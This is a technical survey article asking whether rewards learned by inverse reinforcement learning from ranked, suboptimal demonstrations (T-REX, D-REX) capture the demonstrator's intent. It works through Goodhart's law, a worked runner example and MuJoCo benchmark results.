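# Whether Costs Extrapolated Beyond the Demonstrator Capture the Demonstrator's Intent

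## Learned costs, demonstrators and what extrapolation means

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program observes behavior and infers a reward function that would explain it. Control engineers call the same problem inverse optimal control and usually speak of a cost to minimize, which is a reward with its sign reversed. Most methods assume that the demonstrator, the person or program whose behavior the learner observes, is good at the task. A smaller group of methods starts from demonstrations known to be poor, fits a reward function to them, and then optimizes that function so that the learner outperforms the demonstrator. Their success doesn't show whether the fitted function captures what the demonstrator was trying to do or only continues a trend that happened to run through the demonstrations.

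### States, features and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state, perhaps partly by chance. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action. *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020) gives two examples. A chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, while a robot driving to a target might receive the negative of its remaining distance at every step. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning searches for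 a policy with a high expected return, largely by trial and error.

Rewards are commonly built from features, which are measured or learned properties of a state. In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum,

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where each φ is a feature and each w its weight. The return of a trajectory is then the same weighted sum applied to the feature totals along it. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted such a function to satellite-positioning records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their 22 features counted the miles of each kind of road on a route and the turns of each kind. The fitted weights came out as costs in seconds, including a fixed 1.4 seconds for every road segment. In later work the features are often the internal activations of a neural network, and nobody chooses them or gives them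 names.

### Why the fit ends at the demonstrator's level

Demonstrations alone do not determine a reward function. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal, so it explains every demonstration equally well. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some differences between candidate rewards, such as scale, are harmless because they never change the best policy. Other differences do change it, but perhaps only in states the demonstrator never visited. A learner that does better than the demonstrator is likely to reach those states.

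In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed working around the ambiguity by matching the demonstrator's feature totals. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, then two policies with the same expected totals have the same expected return, whatever the weights are. A learner that matches the demonstrator's totals therefore does as well as the demonstrator without learning the true weights.

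Many policies can match the same totals, however, so Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy to choose among them. Their method picks the distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrated totals and adds the fewest assumptions beyond them. When actions have predictable results, this distribution makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its return, so a route worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The algorithm raises a feature's weight when the demonstrations contain more of that feature than the model predicts, and lowers it when they contain less. It stops when the totals agree, at which point the learner performs at the demonstrator's level by construction.

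As Gleave and Toyer explain, the maximum entropy model treats a suboptimal action as a random mistake, which lets it accommodate demonstrations that are not perfectly optimal under any reward except a trivial one, such as zero everywhere. A program that optimizes the fitted reward without the randomness could avoid some of those mistakes and do a little better than the average demonstration. But if a driver consistently brakes late at every junction, late braking appears in the feature totals, and the fit will tend to treat it as something the driver values. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, grant that maximum entropy methods tolerate limited and occasional errors, but object that such methods still look for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, which ties the learner's performance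 to the demonstrator's.

### What lets a learner aim higher

To outperform the demonstrator, the learner needs information about what counts as an improvement, and one source is prior knowledge of the features. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire observed that feature matching guarantees that the learner does almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". They removed the upper limit by assuming that the designer knows whether more of each feature is good or bad, which leaves only the sizes of the weights unknown.

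Syed and Schapire then treated learning as a game. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent picks the non-negative weights under which that policy compares worst with the expert's. The learner does best by choosing the policy with the largest worst-case margin over the expert. This margin is never negative, because the learner can always tie by matching the expert. If some policy achieves more of every feature than the expert does, it wins under any weights the opponent picks, and the margin is positive. This improvement depends entirely on knowing the signs of the weights. Syed and Schapire showed that if the designer is unsure of them and includes each feature together with its negation, the margin falls to exactly zero and the algorithm goes back to mimicking the expert.

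Another way to supply the missing information is to rank the demonstrations from worst to best. T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), introduced by Brown and colleagues, uses such a ranking to train a neural network that gives each state a reward, so that higher-ranked trajectories receive higher total returns. Nobody has to specify the signs of the features, because the network learns which ones rise or fall with rank. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) also removed the need for a human ranking. Its method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), trains a copy of the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random action to the copy, and ranks the results on the assumption that more noise means worse behavior.

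### The pairwise ranking loss

Both methods fit the reward with the same loss function, a number that training tries to make small. Take two trajectories, A and B, of which B ranks higher. The network predicts a reward for every state, and adding these up gives a predicted return for each trajectory, J(A) and J(B). The model converts the two returns into a probability that B is the better one:

P(B better than A) = exp J(B) / (exp J(A) + exp J(B)).

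The loss for the pair is −log P. This formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952.

Suppose a simulated hopping robot covers 2 meters in run A and 3 in run B, and the network currently assigns one point per meter. The predicted returns are 2 and 3, P is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the network had the order backwards, with returns of 3 and 2, the loss would be about 1.31. The all-zero reward gives P = 0.5 and a loss of about 0.69, so even a single ranked pair penalizes it. The loss depends only on the gap between the returns, so adding ten points to both changes nothing, while widening the gap to 3 lowers the loss to about 0.05.

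Now suppose that the robot also leans forward for 2 seconds in run A and for 3 seconds in run B. A reward of one point per second of leaning produces the same returns and the same loss as a reward of one point per meter. This pair therefore gives no reason to prefer either reward, although a program that optimized leaning could make the robot fall over. More pairs help only if they separate leaning from distance, for example by including a run in which the robot leans a lot but stays in place.

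Twelve ranked demonstrations give 66 pairwise comparisons. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out every set of weights that would reverse it. Brown and colleagues proved in the D-REX paper that random constraints of this kind shrink the set of candidate rewards exponentially; by their formula, seven are enough to remove 99 percent of it. They also acknowledge that nobody can draw such constraints at random without knowing the reward. Successive snapshots of one learner tend to differ in similar ways, so many of their comparisons are likely to rule out the same candidates.

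The same loss has since become standard well outside robotics. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) review language-model training in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* and describe how the loss is used to fit reward models to human preferences between pairs of answers. They say that comparisons can help a learner outperform its demonstrators because people are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing a good one.

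### Intent, ground-truth reward and learned reward

In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues define extrapolation formally. A learned policy extrapolates beyond the demonstrator if its expected return is higher than the demonstrations' average return, and beyond the best demonstration if it is higher than every demonstration's return. All of these returns are computed with the true reward function, which the learner never sees.

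They also prove a condition that guarantees extrapolation beyond the average. The demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible return must exceed the sum of two terms. The first is the distance between the learned policy's feature totals and those of the best policy. The second is the learned reward's largest error in any state, multiplied by 2/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, the multiplier is 200. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a policy may beat its demonstrator without meeting it. But the largest error may occur in a state that appears in no demonstration, so a good fit to the demonstrations does not limit it.

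The definition relies on a "true reward function", a phrase the literature often uses for things that can differ. The demonstrator's intent is what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, successfully or not. The ground-truth reward is the function somebody wrote into a simulated task, such as forward speed for a running robot or the score in a video game. The learned reward is the function the algorithm fitted. Brown and colleagues connect intent to ground truth by assuming that the demonstrator is trying, possibly without success, to optimize the true reward.

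In most of the experiments, the researchers made that assumption true by design. The demonstrator is usually a reinforcement learning program that they trained on the ground-truth reward and stopped early. For the robot tasks in the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues saved a copy of such a program after every five training steps, recorded one trajectory from each copy, and ranked the trajectories by their ground-truth returns. The researchers therefore know the demonstrator's objective, and they use the same reward to evaluate the method. The paper also includes recordings of novice human players, but these too were ranked by game score. Such experiments can show that a method recovers a known objective from poor attempts at it, but not whether that objective correctly describes what a person wanted, because the objective is given in advance.

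A driving simulation by Syed and Schapire shows how far a demonstrator's intent can diverge from the ground truth. Their features encoded that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. One expert drove at the slowest speed and deliberately tried to hit other cars and go off the road, averaging 2.23 collisions per second. After observing it, their algorithm drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. The learner did far better than its demonstrator by the reward the designers had in mind, but failed completely by the demonstrator's own aims. The reported speed, collision and off-road figures were the same when the algorithm ran with no expert, so the sensible driving evidently came from the signs of the features and owed little or nothing to the demonstrations.

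The Pittsburgh taxi drivers were real people with intentions of their own, which Ziebart and colleagues assumed to be some compromise among time, safety, stress, fuel and other costs. There was no ground-truth reward to check the fitted one against, so the researchers tested it by predicting routes they had held back. On average, the predicted route shared about 79 percent of its distance with the one the driver took. This is a reasonable test of whether a model predicts drivers, but it gives little indication of whether optimizing the fitted costs harder would produce routes the drivers would have liked better.

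Studies of extrapolation in simulated tasks therefore rely on two kinds of evidence, and both use the ground-truth reward as a stand-in for intent. The first is agreement between rewards. Researchers compute the return of each trajectory in a set under both the learned reward and the ground-truth reward, then check whether the two rise together, often by computing a correlation. The result depends on which trajectories are in the set. In the D-REX experiments, the better-than-demonstrator examples came from programs that had trained for longer on the ground-truth reward. Agreement on those examples is encouraging, but a program that optimizes the learned reward may behave quite differently.

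The second kind of evidence is the ground-truth performance of the optimized policy. Researchers train a new policy on the learned reward alone and then score its behavior with the ground-truth reward. Unlike a correlation over recorded trajectories, this tests the behavior that optimization produces. But the score depends on the optimizer and on chance as well as on the quality of the learned reward. A poor score may mean only that training failed, and a good one may come from a trick that the learned reward did little to encourage.

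## The argument that extrapolation follows an assumed direction

Brown and colleagues write in the T-REX paper that ranking lets a network identify features that correlate with rank "in a manner that can be extrapolated beyond the demonstrations". A skeptic can accept this and still doubt that the result captures intent, because a feature that correlated with rank among poor runs may no longer indicate improvement at levels that no demonstrator reached.

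This doubt is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law. The relevant one here is extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leaves the range where a measure tracks the goal and enters a range where the two behave very differently. Applied to ranked demonstrations, the argument runs as follows:

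1. A ranking shows only which way the features improve within the range that the demonstrations cover.
2. The fitted reward assumes that this direction persists outside the range.
3. An optimizer looks for the highest learned reward, which lies at the extreme of what the environment allows.
4. If the learned reward omits a limit or a trade-off, the optimizer will therefore run into it there.

### A runner with a best speed

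Suppose a demonstrator wants a robot to run fast without wearing out its joints. The true reward for each time step at speed v is v − 0.1v², where 0.1v² is the penalty for wear. The demonstrator manages three runs, at constant speeds of 1, 2 and 3, and correctly ranks the fastest as the best. A program then fits the reward v, which reproduces the ranking.

| Speed, and learned reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
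|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

The learned reward is the same function throughout, but its correlation with the true reward depends on which speeds are included. The correlation is 0.995 over the three demonstrations and 0.96 over the whole-number speeds from 1 to 5. Over those from 1 to 9 it is exactly 0, because the true reward rises up to 5 and then falls symmetrically. From 5 to 9 it is −0.96.

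The result of optimization depends on the robot's top speed. The learner beats the best demonstration at any speed between 3 and 7. With a top speed of 6, it earns 2.4, and an experimenter would report a success. With a top speed of 10, it earns 0, less than the worst demonstration. The D-REX definition of extrapolation requires only that the learner beat the demonstrations' average, which is 1.53 here. The learner does so up to a speed of about 8.1, so it can meet the definition while running well past the best speed.

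Among rewards of the form v + bv², the ranking is compatible with any best speed above 2.5, and also with no best speed. Placing the run at 3 above the run at 2 requires b to be greater than −0.2, and the other comparisons do not narrow the range of b further. The true reward (b = −0.1), the learned reward (b = 0) and a reward with b = −0.19, whose best speed is near 2.6, all reproduce the ranking.

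### What a ranking can reveal

Premise 1 is correct for these three runs but too strong as a claim about rankings in general. Suppose the demonstrator adds a run that spends half its time at speed 1 and half at speed 3. Its average true reward is 1.5, compared with 1.6 for the steady run at speed 2. The two runs tie under the learned reward v, so ranking the steady run higher would show that the reward curves downward, even without a faster demonstration. It would not show where the decline begins, because any negative b above −0.2 would still fit.

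A judge's mistakes can carry more information than a perfect ranking. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) analyzes a judge who sometimes prefers the worse of two trajectories, but does so less often as the gap in return grows. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the judge picks the better trajectory 73 percent of the time, the gap is about one unit. The paper proves that the full distribution of such choices, over all possible trajectory fragments, determines the reward of every transition that can occur, whereas noiseless comparisons reveal only an order. But those fragments include behavior far beyond anything a poor demonstrator produces, so the theorem is little help with only a dozen slow runs.

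Knowing how bad each demonstration is would also help. If the demonstrator knew that the run at speed 3 achieved at least 80 percent of the best possible reward, that alone would rule out v for a robot that can reach speed 10, because under v the run would achieve only 30 percent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) similarly uses suboptimal agents to reduce ambiguity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) sets an upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall and discards every reward under which some demonstrator would exceed its limit.

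A new demonstrator is certain to narrow the set if its limit is smaller than the share of discounted time it spends on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already visited. If earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the new one spends 20 percent of its discounted time on new pairs, the limit must be below 0.002, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs sum to 1. That limit is hard to meet for someone who finds the task hard to do and perhaps hard to score.

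### Why the fitted reward keeps going straight

Premise 2 is about the function the program fits. The T-REX reward networks for simulated robots have three layers of 256 ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of these units computes a function made of flat pieces joined at kinks. Beyond the last kink, the function continues in a straight line.

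That line starts close to the training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that for very wide two-layer ReLU networks, the slope along any direction from the origin settles to a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. In their experiments with other depths and widths, a straight line always accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in the network's predictions outside the training range. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The proof does not strictly cover T-REX, which uses a ranking loss and takes the robot's whole state as input, whereas Xu and colleagues trained on numerical targets with a squared-error loss, but the networks in both cases are piecewise linear.

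More precise data would not fix the problem. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual bound for straight segments that join points on a curve: the error between neighboring points is at most h²/8 times the curve's largest second derivative, where h is the spacing. In the runner example, a network that receives the true rewards at speeds 1, 2 and 3 and joins them with straight lines is therefore off by at most 0.025 between those speeds. But its last segment has a slope of 0.5, so it predicts a reward of 5.6 at speed 10, where the true reward is 0.

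Extrapolating in a straight line is sometimes correct. If the demonstrator wants as much forward speed as possible, the persistent direction is the intended one. Xu and colleagues also proved that ReLU networks extrapolate linear functions correctly if the training data cover every direction from the origin. Poor demonstrations may not meet this condition. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, or restricted some inputs to one sign, the networks extrapolated even linear functions badly. Runs in which the hopping robot leans more whenever it goes farther also leave some directions uncovered.

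### How far the optimizer goes

Premise 3 is hard to dispute as a description of what a learner is trying to do, but in practice training stops after a fixed number of steps, learners get stuck, and robots have top speeds. A robot with a top speed of 6 will never reach the region where the learned reward v does harm.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when optimization does run to completion. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, a robot optimizes a proxy that includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower it a little further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. One example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue,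 engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two went into the proxy, total utility rose at first and later fell, much as it does for the runner.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving an omitted attribute to its minimum need not do much harm. Their guarantee that every incomplete proxy eventually does unlimited damage requires that the omitted attribute can fall far enough and that the feasible states above any given level of utility form a bounded set. The second condition roughly means that the harm from pushing any attribute to an extreme must eventually outweigh the benefit. Premise 4 is therefore a claim about particular tasks and must be checked for each one.

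Even a proxy that includes every relevant feature can lead to a bad outcome if it weights the features wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. In its example, a restaurant program values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. In a bounded world, some proxy of this kind leads to an outcome as bad as any on the efficient frontier, the set of states where one attribute can improve only at another's expense. Syed and Schapire's worst-case weights guard against this, whereas T-REX and D-REX rely on the weights they fit.

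A small error in the learned reward can also matter if the learner can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a proxy that is correct except that it gives a modest reward to an intermediate state on the way to the goal. A policy that maximizes the average proxy reward stays in that state. Learning from ranked demonstrations seems prone to this mistake, since better runs tend to reach more of the intermediate states, and a network may learn to reward those states even when they don't lead to the goal.

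The harm from optimizing an imperfect measure depends on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treated the discrepancy between the measure and the goal as a random quantity, which they assumed was independent of the goal. They found only a very weak Goodhart effect when the discrepancy follows a normal distribution. When it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme discrepancies are relatively common, and the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, dropped the independence assumption and found that the nature of the effect stays the same when the goal and the discrepancy both have thin tails.

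Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance, because doing so would require a mathematical description of the true goal. They consider the harmful regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI. This goes further than the theorems, which cover specific families of distributions. The runner's demonstrator can also still watch a run at speed 8 and rank it below the run at 3.

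In the T-REX robot tasks, Brown and colleagues supplied one trade-off by hand. They added the benchmark's standard penalty on joint torques to the learned reward. This penalty plays much the same role as 0.1v² does for the runner. Optimizing the penalty alone produced no forward movement, so the learned reward was still necessary. But the combination's good performance is not evidence that the network learned from the ranking how much effort a given speed is worth.

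### The guarantee in the D-REX paper

The reply from theory is that extrapolation can be safe if the learned reward is accurate enough. Theorem 1 of the D-REX paper, by Brown and colleagues, guarantees that the learner beats the demonstrations' average true return if

J(π\*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ).

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, and ‖ε‖∞ is the learned reward's largest error in any state. The feature-count error ε_Φ is the largest difference, for any single feature, between the expected discounted totals under the best policy and the learned one. The theorem also assumes that the absolute values of the feature weights sum to at most 1.

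To prove it, Brown and colleagues bound how far the learner can fall short of the best policy. Differences in features account for at most ε_Φ, and errors in the learned reward account for the rest. In the worst case, the learned reward is too low by ‖ε‖∞ at every step of the best policy and too high by the same amount at every step of the learner's. These errors add 2‖ε‖∞ per step, or 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ) over all discounted steps. If the sum of the two bounds is smaller than the demonstrator's shortfall from the best policy, the learner must outperform the demonstrator.

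With γ = 0.99, a per-step error of 0.01 contributes 2 × 0.01 × 100 = 2. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the guarantee applies only if the demonstrator falls short by more than 2 percent of that maximum plus the feature-count error. A per-step error of 0.5 contributes 100. No demonstrator can fall short by more than that, so the guarantee never applies.

The runner example shows how misleading the error on the demonstrations can be. Rewriting the learned reward as 0.6v + 0.35 does not change the ranking, the correlations, or the speed an optimizer would choose. The rewritten reward is wrong by only 0.05 at each demonstrated speed. If that were the largest error anywhere, the reward-error term would be 10, far below the demonstrator's shortfall of about 97 for runs that continue indefinitely. But the error at speed 10 is 6.35, which makes the term 1,270. The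 feature-count error adds 500, because the learner runs at speed 10 and the best policy runs at speed 5.

A correlation averages over the behavior in the sample, whereas ‖ε‖∞ depends on the single worst state, which may not be in the sample. Even a much stricter test than correlation leaves this gap. Cross and colleagues suppose that human values vary continuously over a bounded world, and that testers confirm a proxy is nearly correct on all but a tiny fraction of sampled states. However strict the test, some proxy passes it and still leads to the worst possible state under enough optimization. They construct such a proxy by adding a narrow spike to the true values at the worst state.

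Their theorem proves that such proxies exist but does not show that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues describe their spike as unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. But the runner example does not need a spike. It uses a straight line, which is about as natural as a function can be, and the line fails because the sample ends at 3. A correlation can support a guarantee if the optimizer also stays close to the sampled behavior, but Theorem 1 does not require this.

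The guarantee also covers only improvement over the demonstrator. A demonstrator with a larger shortfall is easier to beat, even with a fairly inaccurate reward. Kim and colleagues point out that beating the demonstrator is different from recovering the rewards under which the optimal behavior ranks highest. They constructed cases in which demonstrations come arbitrarily close to optimal behavior, yet a ranking-based estimator keeps choosing rewards under which the optimal behavior falls short by a fixed amount.

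### How much rankings narrow the candidates

Brown and colleagues offer three results on why rankings should make the learned reward more accurate. Proposition 1 uses a choice among three outcomes. The expert picks the best one, and the true rewards of the other two differ enormously. A learned reward of 1 for the expert's choice and 0 for the others explains the choice perfectly but assigns the same value to a mediocre outcome and a terrible one. If the environment changed and the best outcome became unavailable, the learner would have no reason to avoid the terrible one. Ranking the other two outcomes gives it a reason, but doesn't establish how much worse the terrible one is, because rewards of 1, 0.01 and 0 would satisfy the ranking.

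Proposition 2 measures ambiguity as the volume of feature weights that fit the available information. Knowing the optimal policy constrains the weights, since that policy must do at least as well as every other. A complete ranking of all policies includes those constraints and adds the order among the other policies, so it leaves the same ambiguity or less. But a ranking of poor demonstrations does not include the optimal policy, so the proposition does not imply that a dozen ranked poor demonstrations are more informative than one expert demonstration.

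The earlier figure of seven random comparisons for 99 percent comes from Corollary 1. Removing x percent of the wrong candidates takes

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

random comparisons, because the derivation treats each one as cutting the remaining candidates in half.

Real rankings exclude far fewer directions than successive halving would. If the runner's reward has two features, v and v², each comparison excludes half of the possible directions for the pair of weights. The three comparisons among the three demonstrations leave 48 percent of the directions, rather than the 12.5 percent that three successive halvings would leave, because the comparisons overlap heavily. Ranking demonstration 3 above demonstration 1 excludes only directions that the other two comparisons already exclude.

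Truly random comparisons might not solve this either. The derivation assumes that all wrong candidates are equally easy to eliminate, but weights close to the true ones are harder to eliminate because they give the same answer in most comparisons. The runner's true weights are 1 and −0.1 and the learned ones are 1 and 0, so the two directions are less than 6 degrees apart. A comparison that excludes a randomly oriented half of the directions, while keeping the true one, has about a 3 percent chance of excluding the learned weights. After seven such comparisons, the learned weights, which send the robot to speed 10, would remain about 80 percent of the time.

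The count does not include missing features, because Corollary 1 assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features the learner has. If the only feature is v, a single comparison shows that its weight is positive, and every positive weight leads to the same behavior. By this measure there is nothing left to learn, even though the cost of wear is missing. In Theorem 1 that cost becomes part of ε, and more comparisons among slow runs do not reduce it. A neural network can form new features as it trains, but it can reproduce the ranking of these three runs without v². Adding a run at speed 8 ranked below the run at speed 3 would require a feature beyond v, such as v², because no weight on v alone can reproduce the full ranking.

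## Simulated running and hopping with ranked demonstrations

The runner in the example above has a best speed that its slow demonstrations do not show. The robots on which Brown and colleagues tested T-REX are much closer to a case where faster is nearly always better. HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner, Hopper is a single jointed leg, and Ant is a four-legged body. All three are simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo, and the stated goal for each is to move forward as fast as possible without falling.

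### From checkpoints to a learned reward

The demonstrations came from copies of a program saved while it trained on the ground-truth reward with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method. The 500 training steps yielded 100 runs of 1,000 time steps each. The researchers gave T-REX only the worst runs by true return, in overlapping stages. In HalfCheetah, stage 1 contains the 9 worst runs, and stage 2 adds the next 3.

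Nine runs provide only 36 comparisons, which is very little data for a large neural network. Brown and colleagues therefore cut the runs into 50-step snippets, drew 5,000 random pairs, and labeled the snippet from the higher-ranked run as better. Some of these labels are wrong because a good run can contain a bad snippet.

Both snippets in a pair have the same length, so adding a constant to every state's reward leaves the loss unchanged, and the comparisons do not determine that constant. This is harmless in HalfCheetah, where every run lasts 1,000 steps. In Hopper and Ant, a fall normally ends the run, so a positive constant encourages the robot to stay up and a negative one encourages it to fall early.

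To limit overfitting, the researchers trained five networks on different random pairs, divided each network's output by its standard deviation, and averaged the results. Averaging reduces errors that the networks do not share. But each network extrapolates linearly far from its training data, so their average does too. The researchers then added the control penalty to the average by hand and trained a new policy on the sum with PPO.

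The learned reward stayed fixed during this training. *Imitating the Imperfect* (November 2026) criticizes T-REX and D-REX for this, because the new policy may reach states that no demonstration contains. Its method instead keeps updating the scoring model with data that the policy collects as it trains.

### Distance traveled

Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by return but evaluated the new policies by how far forward the robot moved. Each T-REX figure below is an average over 25 trials, with five test runs for each of five training runs. The last column gives the distance for PPO trained on the ground-truth reward.

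| Task and stage | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by return | T-REX, ranked by time | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 9 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 51.39 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 12 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 54.90 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 24 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 154.67 | 199.11 |
| Hopper 1 | 9 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 10.66 | 15.94 |
| Hopper 2 | 12 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 11.41 | 15.94 |
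| Hopper 3 | 18 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 11.17 | 15.94 |
| Ant 1 | 12 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 5.55 | 182.23 |
| Ant 2 | 40 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 1.28 | 182.23 |

With rankings by return, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases. In HalfCheetah's stage 1 it went almost four times as far as the best demonstration, but this was less than a quarter of the distance PPO reached when trained on the true reward. In stage 3 it reached 72 percent of PPO's distance. In Hopper's stage 1 it came within about 5 percent of PPO's result. T-REX did worse in Hopper's stage 2 than in stage 1, even though stage 2 added three better runs to the same nine, so the differences between stages are probably partly due to chance or problems in training.

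The Hopper results are less conclusive than they look, because an imitation method also beat the demonstrator there. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a policy to behave so much like the demonstrator that a classifier cannot tell them apart. It receives the demonstrator's actions but no ranking. In Hopper it traveled 8.09, 10.99 and 12.63 at the three stages, farther than the best demonstration at every stage and farther than T-REX at stage 2. Evidently a robot can outdo these demonstrations without learning what counts as improvement. In HalfCheetah, GAIL traveled 7.39, 8.42 and 26.28, always less than the best demonstration, so T-REX's success there is better evidence that the ranking helped.

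### A reward that is mostly speed

HalfCheetah is also the task with the simplest reward. According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the documentation for the current version, the reward at each step is the forward velocity minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. A step lasts 0.05 seconds, so each meter forward adds 20 points, and a run of 199.11 meters earns about 3,982 points for movement. The six torques, each between −1 and 1, can subtract at most 600 points over 1,000 steps.

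The torque term is the control penalty that Brown and colleagues added by hand. The network therefore only had to learn to reward forward velocity, which is one of the 17 numbers in the robot's standard observation. A network that gave this number a positive weight and ignored the others would have recovered everything missing from the reward except the right balance between speed and effort.

T-REX still found a useful direction of improvement from nine poor runs, without the information Syed and Schapire's method requires about whether each feature raises or lowers the reward. But the experiment hardly tests whether such a direction holds beyond the demonstrations, because HalfCheetah's reward is defined so that it does.

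### Ant and the extrapolation plots

To examine the learned rewards directly, Brown and colleagues plotted each trajectory's predicted return against its true return, after rescaling the predictions to the range of the true returns. The plots include the demonstrations and other trajectories, some of them much better than any demonstration. If predicted return keeps rising with true return beyond the demonstrator's range, the learned reward ranks the better trajectories correctly, even though it was not trained on them.

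Brown and colleagues report that T-REX surpasses the demonstrator when this correlation is strong and positive. The correlation is weaker in Ant, which they say is why the stage 2 policy traveled 7.34 when the best demonstration had traveled 54.64. The explanation is plausible, but the plots show rewards learned from stage 1 demonstrations, not the stage 2 reward that failed. In Ant's stage 1, T-REX did beat the best demonstration, though only by 4.93 to 1.56.

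Ant's ground-truth reward may be part of the problem. In the current version, documented in the Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the robot receives one point for every step it stays upright, or up to 1,000 points per run. The penalty for its eight torques can reach 4,000 points per run, while moving 1.56 meters earns about 31. Among the worst runs, the ranking by return probably depended much more on torque use and staying upright than on distance.

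Such a reward can favor a robot that barely moves. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that survival bonuses led its search to find policies that stood still for a thousand steps, and that subtracting the bonus during training solved the problem. A network could therefore learn Ant's ranking correctly and still produce very little forward movement. This is a weaker explanation for stage 2, where the best demonstration earned about 1,093 points from movement. Ant's return is still an imperfect measure of Brown and colleagues' stated goal of moving forward as fast as possible.

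### Rankings by time and rankings with mistakes

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with the same demonstrations ranked by when PPO had produced them instead of by return, on the assumption that later runs are better. The resulting policies beat the best demonstration at every stage of HalfCheetah and Hopper, but the results were sometimes less stable. In HalfCheetah's stage 3, the average distance rose to 154.67, but the standard deviation was 57.43, compared with 3.84 for the ranking by return.

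Ranking runs by time means that nobody has to judge them. The experiment still depends on the ground-truth reward, however, because the demonstrator was training on that reward and returns under it determined which runs went into each stage. A person who practices a task may also change in ways unrelated to the goal, such as becoming tired or careless, and a ranking by time would treat those changes as progress.

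In a separate test on Hopper's stage 1, the researchers started from the correct ranking and randomly swapped neighboring runs. T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15 percent of the pairs, or roughly 5 of the 36. Swapping two neighbors reverses only one pair, so at this level most of the mistakes involve runs of similar quality. A judge with a consistent bias is a harder case. If the judge always preferred runs in which the robot stayed more upright, the errors would all favor upright posture, and a network could learn that bias as part of the reward.

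### The faster crawl

The HalfCheetah recordings show where the extra distance came from. The demonstrator learned to crawl first and only later tried to walk upright. T-REX learned a similar but faster crawl from the stage 1 demonstrations, and a somewhat steadier version of the best demonstration's gait from stage 2. It learned a nearly optimal gait only from stage 3. Brown and colleagues describe the fast crawl as capturing "some of the intent" behind the demonstrations.

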